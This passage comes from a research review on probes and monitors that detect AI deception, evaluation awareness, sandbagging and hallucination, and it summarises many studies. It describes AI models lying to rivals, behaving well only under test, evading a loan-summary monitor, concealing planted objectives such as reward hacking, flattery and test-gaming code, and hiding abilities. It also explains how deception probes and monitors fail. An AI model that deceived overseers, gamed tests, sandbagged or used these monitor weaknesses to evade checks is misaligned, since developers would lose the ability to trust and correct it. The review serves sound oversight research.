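Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B on the game until it lied to every rival in the test. At the last layer, the probe trained only on conversations with allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit over three training runs, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still readable. An investigator who saw only the 0.006 might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

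The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which might explain part of the improvement. It may also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. To check this, Jayabahu had the model work out the bit by comparing two quantities, such as the lengths of two queues. When Gemma was instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both groups scored no better than chance up to layer 16, but its score rose to 1.000 in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, though Gemma lied to only some of the rivals.

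Aliasing does not always reverse a probe's scores. Two other models gave every rival the same answer, whatever the secret bit was, and their ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. The labels fit both readings, and the model's activations determine which one the probe learns.

A probe that reads the wrong thing can make a monitor miss lies and raise false alarms. Suppose a model is trained to lie to rivals, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the model's answer differs from what the probe reads as the truth. If the probe actually reads the answer the model was trained to give, the monitor misses every lie the model tells a rival as trained, and it raises a false alarm if the model slips and tells a rival the truth.

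### Sarcasm, games and rehearsals

Deception probes can have similar problems because their deceptive training examples have much in common besides deception. In *Position* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues tested two existing probes on Llama 3.3 70B. One was the probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, and the other was trained on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie, such as an employee who wants a day off.

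The researchers wrote prompts that lead the model to write false or deceptive text without trying to fool anyone. In one group, the model completes a sentence sarcastically. In another, it plays "wrong answers only" and describes the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines. In a third, it is an actor playing a student and recites the scripted excuse "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." The researchers labelled all the replies honest, so any alarm the probe raises on them counts as false.

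Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the replies in the sarcasm, wrong-answers, recital and counterfactual-statement tests. They flagged less than 36% when the model spoke as an alien new to Earth, and when it paraphrased or translated someone else's deceptive line. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with outdated beliefs, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the replies and the instruction-pair probe flagged 4%.

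Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes don't detect an intention to deceive, but may respond to role-play, false statements or the topic of deception. The recital, paraphrase and translation tests all reuse deceptive lines from the same role-play data, but only the recitals set off nearly constant alarms, so the content of the lie can't be the whole explanation. The actor's role may matter, and so may the wording, since the translations are in Spanish and the paraphrases can include an introduction and a comment.

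The low false-positive rate on the alien test is harder to interpret, because the alien in the published example correctly names Russia as the largest country. The rate may be low only because the probes seldom flag true statements.

### Personas with false beliefs

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* examines role-play more closely. Three models adopted 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Orwell's *1984*. For each question, the researchers collected a false answer from the persona and a true answer from the same model as a "helpful assistant". They counted the persona's answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says by default, although others would call it honest acting.

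Six existing probes separated the two groups of answers fairly well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.94. But only the false answers came from a persona, so a probe could distinguish them by the system prompt alone. The researchers removed this clue by placing both answers after the persona's prompt. The probes then had to distinguish, for example, a conspiracy theorist who says the moon landing was filmed in a studio from one who says it was real.

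The instruction-pair probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Another probe, which reads the model's activations on its answer to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Both now tended to give true answers higher deception scores than false ones.

To find out why, the researchers built three more tests, each of which sets truth against one suspected confounder:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains wrong answers that earned a reward, so the model considers another wrong answer more probable than the right one.
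- **Persona belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but might not say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

These are the AUROCs on Llama for four existing probes and one that the researchers designed themselves:

| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
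|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

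Compliance was the worst problem. All but one of the existing probes scored below chance on it, so they tended to rate a disobedient true answer as more deceptive than an obedient false one. The exception scored 0.956 on compliance but below chance on other tests, including 0.000 on persona belief.

The researchers' own probe, in the last row, was trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols. Some of the training questions included an instruction to answer wrongly. For those questions, the false answer was both the obedient one and the more probable one, so the probe could not use obedience or probability as a substitute for truth. The probe in the row above had nearly the same training data without these instructions and scored 0.105 on compliance, so the instructions are the likely reason for the improvement.

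The researchers built the training data to remove these confounders, so, as they acknowledge, the perfect scores are unsurprising. The 0.976 score with the same persona prompt is better evidence because the probe was not trained on any of the personas. It scored at least 0.900 on every persona test across all three models.

On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three confounder tests, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. The probe must therefore be affected by at least one other confounder that the researchers did not test.

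The new probe would probably also do badly on Gupta and colleagues' examples of honest sarcasm. It learned to detect statements that contradict the model's default beliefs, and a sarcastic remark contradicts them. Flagging the remark would be a false alarm if the probe is meant to detect intent, though it would be correct if the probe is meant to detect falsehoods.

### Pirates, poets and more varied training data

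A change in writing style can make a probe err, even when the style has nothing to do with truth. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or deceptive. On ordinary replies, the probes scored at least 0.998. Kumar then told the models to also write in one of eight styles, such as pirate talk, poetry, slang or formal academic prose.

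The probe on the largest model degraded most. It averaged 0.485 over the eight styles and never exceeded 0.544, so an honest response in a pirate style, for example, was about as likely to get a high deception score as a deceptive one. The 4-billion-parameter model's probe averaged 0.759. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned.

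Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four. For the largest model, the probe averaged 0.983 on the unseen styles. Kumar concludes that the earlier collapse was entirely due to narrow training data.

The two experiments used different layers, so the comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The probe trained without extra styles averaged 0.485 on these four styles at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34. Adding the styles to the training data at layer 34 raised the average to 0.983. The change of layer made a much larger difference than the varied training data, which helped most with sarcasm, raising the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.932.

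### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Kumar's data contain another confounder, the instruction to deceive. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly despite a prompt telling it to lie. The probe did not distinguish these replies from real lies. On the largest model, its AUROC against honest replies was 0.998 for the correct answers and 1.000 for the lies. Kumar infers that the probe detects the deceptive prompt, or perhaps an intention that the prompt creates, whether or not the reply is false.

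If the probe detects the instruction to lie rather than the lying itself, it could raise a false alarm when a user tells a model to lie and the model refuses. It could also miss lies that a model tells without being instructed to. These spontaneous lies matter more for a monitor, but they are harder to collect and label.

Training on spontaneous lies seems to avoid some of the problem. Luikham tested instruction-trained probes on spontaneous replies, and also tested the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous replies reached an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed replies and 0.981 on new spontaneous ones. Spontaneous lies don't follow an instruction to lie, so the probe has to use another signal. Luikham also suggests that noisier labels may have kept it from relying on features specific to one setting.

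The point at which a probe reads the model's activity also matters. An instruction to lie is in the prompt before the model starts to reply, but a spontaneous lie may leave little trace that early. A probe trained and tested on spontaneous cases reached only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt. Luikham also compared the directions that separate deceptive from honest cases in the instructed and spontaneous settings, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For invented facts, the similarity was 0.519 over the tokens of the reply but only 0.052 at the last token of the prompt.

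An overall score can hide a probe's failure on spontaneous lies, the lies that testers most need to catch. Suppose a test compares 900 instructed lies and 100 spontaneous ones with the same set of honest replies. A probe with an AUROC of 1.00 on the instructed lies and 0.60 on the spontaneous ones would have an overall AUROC of 0.96, even though it barely works on the spontaneous ones.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

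Some researchers want to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested, because such a model might behave well only during tests. A probe for this evaluation awareness needs examples of tests and of real use, which often differ in format.

If every test prompt in the training data is a multiple-choice question and every real prompt is an informal request, format perfectly predicts which prompts are tests. The probe might then flag a student's multiple-choice homework question as a test and miss a test that resembles an ordinary request. To separate format from evaluation, the builder has to add tests written as informal requests and real requests written as multiple-choice questions.

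Labels that record where a prompt came from do not establish whether the model recognised it as a test. Gupta and colleagues recommend treating a statement such as "the model recognized it was being evaluated" as a hypothesis that requires independent evidence. Even a probe that perfectly separates tests from real use would not be enough, since it might detect a difference that does not affect the model's behaviour.

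### Checks that expose a confounder

The most direct check for false alarms is to run the probe on **hard negatives**, which are cases that lack the failure but share a suspected confounder with it, such as recited lies or angry customers with ordinary questions. The builder then counts how many the probe flags. Gupta and colleagues recommend writing down two to five alternative explanations for a result, which also gives the builder a list of hard negatives to collect. The check cannot reveal a confounder that nobody thought of. If the hard negatives differ from ordinary cases in several ways, a high false-positive rate also doesn't identify which feature is responsible. A recital, for example, combines a role, quoted speech and a false statement, so the builder would have to vary these one at a time.

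**Separating correlated variables** means including examples of every combination of the target and the suspected confounder. For the refund probe, these are the four rows of the first table in this section. Testing on these combinations shows whether the probe responds to the refund or the anger. Training on them as well makes anger less useful for predicting the refund, so the probe is less likely to rely on it.

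However, this check requires labelled failures without the confounder, and a builder may have none. Jayabahu points out that someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving may have no labelled examples of deception. The number of combinations also doubles with each yes-or-no variable, so five variables have 32. A sixth variable that the builder left out could still be aliased with the target.

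**Freezing the probe** means training it once and using the same weights in every condition. This exposes differences that come from retraining. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and, for each wording, trained a new probe only on conversations with allies. Across 14 wordings, these probes' AUROC for the true bit in conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of the truth. A frozen probe, trained under another wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations. For one wording, the new probe and the frozen probe were both right about every ally conversation in the validation data, but with rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

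A frozen probe keeps any confounder it learned in training, so consistent scores do not rule one out. It can also fail because the new task differs from the one it was trained on. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on a stated bit to a bit the model had to work out, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes retrained on the new task reached 1.000. Both scores are therefore worth reporting together.

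Reporting results separately for each cause of false alarms reveals failures that an average hides. For example, unfamiliar topics confused the chatbot's deception probe but barely raised its overall false-positive rate. A probe that flags most recited lines would be useless to a theatre company, but a bank might never notice the problem.

This check works only for causes that someone has labelled, and it needs enough cases of each. If a probe flags none of 20 recitals, its actual false-positive rate on recitals could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

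## What counts as ground truth for a probe?

Checking a deception probe for confounders requires knowing which replies are deceptive. To label a reply as deceptive, someone has to judge what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they need to test a deception detector properly. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Misremembering a date or writing a false line for a character in a play doesn't count.

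The most worrying case is a model that behaves well in tests so that its developers will release it. The developers might have little evidence of this except the detector's output, so they would want good evidence that the detector works before taking a costly step such as halting a deployment.

### How wrong labels distort a probe's score

Suppose a probe judges 100 replies and gets 90 right, but the tester has mislabelled ten of the replies. The probe's apparent accuracy depends on how the two sets of errors overlap:

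- If the probe is right about all ten mislabelled replies, it disagrees with the labels on 20 replies and appears to be 80% accurate.
- If the errors are independent, it appears to be 82% accurate on average.
- If the probe is wrong about exactly the ten mislabelled replies, it appears to be 100% accurate.

The tester and the probe are likely to make the same errors when they rely on the same cue. For example, a tester might label every reply to a deceptive instruction as a lie, and the probe might detect the instruction. If the model ignored the instruction and told the truth, both would be wrong, and the probe's error would be scored as correct. The model may have done this often in Kumar's data.

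### Reflex or strategy?

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, but this is an instinct and requires no idea of what the predator thinks. A poker player's deception is strategic, unlike the other two, because the player bluffs to make an opponent believe something and would play differently against an opponent who was likely to see through the bluff.

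Many planted failures may be reflexes, like an opossum playing dead, rather than strategies. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, but the model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about Anthropic's sleeper agents, which may only be responding to a trigger. A probe that detects such a reflex might not detect a strategy, because the two may have little in common inside the model.

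Behaviour that looks sophisticated can be a reflex. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and a second copy of it made the decisions. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to mislead the monitor, or only picked up a habit of writing harshly about some applicants.

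Researchers can test whether deception is a habit or a plan by changing what its target knows. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet and then play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Researchers could similarly tell the loan model that nobody checks its summaries and see whether it still avoids mentioning nationality. A single transcript can't provide this evidence, so labelling even one example may require several experiments.

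### Acting or deceiving?

Role-play can set off false alarms in a probe, and it also makes the labels doubtful. In one scenario from MASK, the honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents and covering up an incident. When the President asked whether everything was secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a scene in which the agent snaps to attention and assures him that all the documents are safe. MASK labels this dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt, but an actor speaking the same line on stage would not be deceiving anyone.

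Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see prompts like those in MASK in real use. Most of the models found most MASK scenarios much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked what job the person who wrote the prompt most likely had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered AI safety researcher. However, the questions may have made the model suspicious, so its answers don't establish that it had noticed anything artificial while playing the agent.

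Another ambiguous example comes from an early version of a test in Liars' Bench. The user asks a multiple-choice question about a virus, says that the right answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to admit it straight away. Gemma may have been trying to refuse while still obeying the instruction to give a letter. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it may instead have been trying to deceive the user but couldn't suppress the disclaimer.

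### Lying or believing something new?

Many tests label a statement a lie when it contradicts something else the model said. In one of the Liars' Bench settings that Goyal and colleagues used, a model counts as lying if its answer differs from the one it gives under neutral conditions. This assumes that the new prompt changed what the model said but not what it believed.

Smith and colleagues tested this assumption by telling Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They then told it to stop role-playing and asked about its identity, but it was very hard to get it to identify itself as Gemini. When they did the same after MASK scenarios, it almost always dropped the character and did so. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

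Gemini might instead have been obeying its system prompt. Smith and colleagues think this is unlikely because asking it to stop role-playing worked when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen." But the word "pretend" also tells the model that it is playing a role, which may have made the user's request clearer. The experiment therefore casts doubt on the label but doesn't show what Gemini believed.

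One approach treats a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behaviour. This works well for animals because their goals are usually clear. If a hungry dog ignores a cupboard, it probably doesn't believe there is food inside. A language model's goals are much less certain, and in an ordinary chat it takes no actions other than writing. If it makes two contradictory statements, an observer has no obvious way to tell which one it believes.

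### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these problems and judge all of them useful but insufficient.

A tester can look for **known falsehoods**, statements the model believes to be false, without trying to establish intent. This category is broader than strategic deception, so examples are easier to collect. But the tester still has to establish what the model believes and decide how to label fiction. A detector of falsehoods could also miss a model that deceives people with true but misleading statements.

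The best reply is to use beliefs that are easy to verify. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a test that keeps a general-knowledge question only if the model gives the same answer in ten out of ten neutral runs. A hint then pushes the model towards a different answer. The ten-run filter excludes most guesses, but the hint might persuade the model, in which case its new answer is sincere. The label is safest for facts that the model is very unlikely to reconsider, such as 7 × 6 = 42.

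Testers can also take labels from **written reasoning**, the text that many models produce before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear, and Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models. However, testers will label deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent. Suppose a model deceives 100 users and writes down its plan in 80 cases. A probe that responds only to the written plans would catch 80% of the deception but score 100% against the labels.

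One defence of these labels is that current models struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down, so silent deception may be less dangerous for now. That evidence is limited, because researchers find it hard to recognise deception that a model doesn't write down. They can partly test whether a probe misses silent deception by training it on written plans and testing it on silent falsehoods. The hint test in *Telling FIBS* could be used for this, since it excludes replies that mention the answer key.

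Researchers can also **train a known belief into a model**. They write many documents that treat a fictional claim as fact, fine-tune the model on them, and then train it to deny the claim. They still have to check that the model accepted the claim, because earlier work found that models sometimes don't, especially if the claim is implausible. Asking the model about the belief is no longer a reliable check once it has learned to hide it.

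Testers can avoid part of this difficulty by using a belief that affects the model's other behaviour. For example, researchers have trained models to believe that the user is a particular gender but not to reveal this belief. It still influences the models' other answers, so a tester can verify it without the model admitting it. This is the most convincing way to induce a lie, although the model might still be playing a role.

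The fourth option is to study **deception in real work**, where models act as well as talk. If a coding agent deletes a file and then reports that the file is intact, the deletion is better evidence of deception than a contradictory statement would be. But the agent may have lost track of what it did, and realistic tasks allow many such innocent explanations.

Researchers therefore often rely on a judge to label the transcripts. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 on agent transcripts. It caught 56.8% of the positive cases at a false-positive rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. The transcripts came from Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as GLM processed them. The probe must therefore have detected something that GLM could pick up from the transcripts, since it had no direct access to Gemini's intention.

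That may be enough for a company that wants to catch false reports of completed work, since it doesn't need to know whether the agent meant to deceive. Smith and colleagues agree that a well-specified behaviour like this is a useful target and may be much more tractable than strategic deception.

Finally, researchers can hope that **probes trained on simple cases will generalise**, as has often happened in machine learning. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can confirm this without labelled examples of strategic deception, though they don't claim that it will fail.

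Evidence so far is mixed on whether probes carry over from instructed to spontaneous deception. Luikham's probe for deception in general did so well. But *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a detector scored 0.90–1.00 on instructed lies and only 0.53–0.72 on spontaneous ones, when it compared each lie with a truthful reply to the same prompt. At the threshold in use, it flagged 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper notes that the missed lies are subtle, so some of the failures may reflect debatable labels. Jayabahu also found that probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions didn't rank a model's actual lies consistently.

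The hope would be more reasonable if probes kept working on progressively harder cases with reliable labels. Researchers could train a probe on instructed lies, then test it on silent falsehoods, trained-in beliefs, and finally agents that misreport their actions. Each success would justify more confidence in the next step, but not certainty.

### A test without labels

Smith and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require anyone to label individual lies. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and only one of them gets the detector. If the detector helps, that player should win more than half the games. Over 400 games, chance alone would move the win rate by about 2.5 percentage points, so a rate of 60% would be strong evidence.

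In the party game Werewolf, the secret werewolves have the most reason to lie, so a detector could help players win by recognising werewolves instead of lies. Testing it on several different games would reduce this risk. The players may also need written reasoning to lie well, and opponents who can read that reasoning don't need a probe.

### What each source of ground truth establishes

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
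|---|---|---|
| Planted failure | Which fault the researchers trained into the model, if they check that it took hold | Whether a natural failure would look the same inside the model |
| Verifiable outcome | That an answer or action was wrong | Whether the model knew, and what caused the error |
| Written reasoning | That the model wrote down a plan to deceive | Deception that the model didn't write down |
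| Human or model judgement | How a transcript looks to a careful reader | Beliefs and intentions that the text doesn't reveal |
| Removing a suspected cause | Whether the cause contributed to the failure | Other causes, and side effects of the removal |

Even careful readers may disagree because they are answering different questions. In another MASK scenario, a church has rodents and a visitor asks whether the staff know. The model says they do, but invents reassuring details about the rodents' location and a pest control company. MASK labels the reply honest because it is truthful about what the staff know. A language model grader that read the whole transcript labeled it deceptive because of the invented details. Smith and colleagues found low agreement between the two kinds of label and often thought the grader was right. But if the grader's labels were the ground truth, the grader would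 score 100% by definition, and nobody could show that a probe did better.

Judgement works much better when the failure is visible in the text. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), De Negri, Sartori and colleagues had a language model identify responses that got stuck repeating themselves and mark where each loop began. Human reviewers confirmed 97–99% of the loops, but accepted the marked starting point in only 74–92% of the confirmed cases.

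### Audits of planted objectives

A planted failure gives researchers a known answer to check against, so they can test whole investigations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, run by Marks and colleagues in 2025. They gave a model a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developers intended. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective without knowing in advance what it was.

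This is good evidence that an audit can uncover a concealed objective, but it comes from one model and four teams. The investigators also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and had an AI agent investigate them.

The models have 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing code that only appears to pass its tests. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

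The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with various tools and submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the difference came from how the researchers planted and concealed them.

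The training method also affected whether looking inside the model helped. On the easiest group of models, tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. A researcher who tested only the easiest group would have recommended tools that slightly reduced success on the harder ones.

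These audits and probe tests share a weakness in their labels, because researchers know what they added to a model but not everything that was already there. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the original model's own quirks, so an investigator could find a real problem and get no credit for it. The audits don't directly test a probe, however, because the investigator has to identify an unknown behaviour, while a probe's builder already has one in mind.

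### Why success on a planted failure may not carry over

Planting a failure in a model makes confounders easier to control, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains. But the training that plants the failure can also change the model in ways that make the failure easier or harder to detect.

Narrow training can make a planted behaviour too easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations. A harmful tendency that developed gradually over long and varied training might be more spread out. Anthropic had a similar worry about the strong signal in its sleeper agents. A probe might detect the trace left by planting a behaviour and miss the same behaviour in a model without that trace.

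Planting can also damage the model and make detection harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models scored 86% as high as the original model on a test of conversation, but only 47% as high on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Some of these faults are easy to miss because the models still follow the planted rule.

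Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a method that did less damage, then tried to uncover the hidden rules with several tools, including the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models with harmless quirks, its performance had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' general knowledge.

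These correlations don't prove that the damage hid the behaviour, since retraining changed several things at once. The 19 models also share three quirks, so they are not 19 independent tests. Still, a low score on a planted failure may reflect a damaged model, and a high score may reflect an artificial trace. Researchers can check for both by planting the same failure in several ways and comparing each model with the original.

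Even if a model with a planted failure looks perfectly natural, the failure may be a different kind from the one a developer needs to catch. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) contrasts a "liar", which its probes caught 96–100% of the time, with a "fanatic", which they missed. If a fanatic sincerely believes that its harmful behaviour is right, there is no deception for a probe to detect. A developer who had validated the probe only on liars could mistake a negative result for evidence that the model was safe.

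### States, outcomes and onsets

A label can be accurate and still mark the wrong event. A state label records a condition, such as an error in the text the model is reading. An outcome label records the result, such as a wrong final answer. An onset label records when the failure began.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, compared a state with an outcome. They tested four models, one of them in two modes, on multi-step arithmetic problems in which they had replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. They then trained a probe to distinguish these corrupted problems from the originals.

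The probes detected the corruption almost perfectly, with AUROCs from 0.98 to 0.997. They also detected a type of error missing from their training data. But among the corrupted problems, they did no better than chance at predicting which corruptions would cause a wrong answer, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.53.

One reason is that all the corrupted problems had the same label in training, so the probes had no examples for learning which errors the model would recover from and which would ruin the answer. A probe trained on final answers might have done better. The near-chance figures are also imprecise. The models solved 23–31% of the uncorrupted problems in ordinary mode, and only those problems could count as failures caused by corruption. The reported percentages imply about 86 problems per condition, so each model had at most about 27 such failures. With so few, chance can move an AUROC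 by about 0.07.

Goel and colleagues also tried to remove the suspected cause. When the probe raised an alarm, the model redid the earlier step and continued from its new answer. The share of problems that set off the probe fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy didn't improve to match. This suggests most wrong answers had another cause. But a model that fails most of these problems may well have replaced one wrong number with another. The uncorrupted originals are a cleaner comparison because they contain the correct number. The models did only a few percentage points better on them, so the corruption caused some failures but not most.

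A probe can also detect the right failure too late. De Negri and colleagues tested probes on repetitive loops in three models, with thresholds that allowed false alarms on about 5% of healthy responses. On Mistral 7B, the probes flagged 99% of the loops, but the first alarm came before the loop in only 26–39% of those cases. The median first alarm came 44 to 108 tokens after the loop began, depending on the probe. Random alarms would have come before the loop about 17% of the time, so the probes did give some warning.

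On the other two models, Apertus and Llama, the main probes gave the first alarm before the loop in 58–72% of cases. The median alarm came 137 to 232 tokens early. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference, because it depends only on whether a probe gives a high score somewhere in a failed response. De Negri and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that flags any response that reaches the 4,096-token limit. Every loop runs to the limit, so the rule has an AUROC of 0.9995 on Mistral, even though it can never stop a loop.

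How much the delay matters depends on what the alarm is for. A typical loop on Mistral began about 3,700 tokens before the limit, so an alarm 108 tokens late would still prevent most of the wasted computation. If an agent is about to delete a customer's files, an alarm just after the deletion would be far less useful. Someone building a monitor for that agent needs labels that mark the last moment when someone could still intervene.

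### Evidence from human lies

Researchers who study human lies have worked with uncertain labels for much longer. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of attempts to detect lies automatically from what people say or write. It combines results from 3,653 classifiers and estimates an average accuracy of 74.4%, where 50% is chance. Only about 12% of the reviewed reports used ground truth that researchers could fully verify, for example by asking people to describe an object the researchers could also see.

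More commonly, researchers assign some participants to lie and others to tell the truth, without checking each statement. Studies with this unverifiable ground truth had accuracy 5.7 percentage points higher than studies with verifiable ground truth, after adjustment for differences such as data source and classifier type. Loconte and colleagues suggest that assigning people to groups may separate lies from truth more cleanly than real life does. In studies that inferred the truth from a plausible indicator, such as a court's decision, accuracy was 5.2 points lower than with verifiable ground truth, perhaps because more of the labels were wrong.

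These are associations between studies, so other differences may explain part of them. They also concern people's words, not a language model's activations, so there is no reason to expect a 5.7-point inflation in tests of probes. But instructing a model to lie and labelling all its replies as lies is much like assigning a participant to lie without checking what they say. Probe researchers can check each reply, and they can rerun the same model on the same question without the instruction, which is impossible with a person who has already answered.

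## When a model answers wrongly, can monitors tell inability from concealment?

It is often easy to tell that a model's answer is wrong but much harder to tell why. The model may lack the necessary knowledge or skill, make a mistake despite having it, or be sandbagging, which means hiding what it can do. Sandbagging worries developers because they test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before deciding which safeguards to use. If a model hid its hacking skills, it would score low on the test, and developers might release it with too few safeguards.

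### Semantic entropy

A model that is guessing will probably change its answer when asked the same question again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) built a monitor on this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They call wrong answers that depend on chance "confabulations". In one of their examples, a model asked to name the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

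The monitor samples several answers to the same question (ten in the main experiments) and groups together those that mean the same thing. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong in one group because, as answers to the same question, each implies the other. The monitor then calculates the entropy of the groups:

SE = −[sum over all meanings c of P(c) × ln P(c)]

In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If seven answers are G12C and three are G12D, the entropy is 0.61. With five meanings and two answers for each, it is 1.61.

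Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.691. A probe trained on the activations of right and wrong answers scored 0.687, and did worse on kinds of questions missing from its training data. Like anomaly monitors, semantic entropy has the advantage of not needing labelled failures.

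Still, 0.790 is modest. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of right answers catches only about 44% of wrong ones. Part of the shortfall comes from errors the method was never meant to catch. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a misconception in the training data, a systematic flaw in reasoning or a lie told for a reward can cause similar errors through a different mechanism. Their test counted all wrong answers, so the method probably does better on confabulations alone.

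The monitor can also give false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others. The monitor treated these as different meanings and flagged the answer, although the model had been consistent.

Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for estimates that need less. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes linear probes that estimate semantic entropy from a model's activations, though they are less accurate than methods that use ten times as much compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate to reduce the compute needed. Both methods still measure uncertainty, so neither solves the problem of errors that a model makes consistently.

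### Ignorance and error

To separate ignorance from error, a researcher needs evidence of whether the model has the relevant knowledge. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) had three models answer each of a large set of factual questions six times. They classified an answer as known if the model gave it every time and unknown if the model never did. They excluded questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time.

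These labels are imperfect. A model with a 20% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt would still fail all six about 26% of the time, and the researchers would label it ignorant.

They then changed the prompt and repeated the questions that each model had answered correctly. The models now got 4–24% of them wrong. The error rate was highest when the prompt contained wrong answers to other questions, but even prompts that asked for factual and precise answers led to errors on 4–12%. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but now named the Arctic fox.

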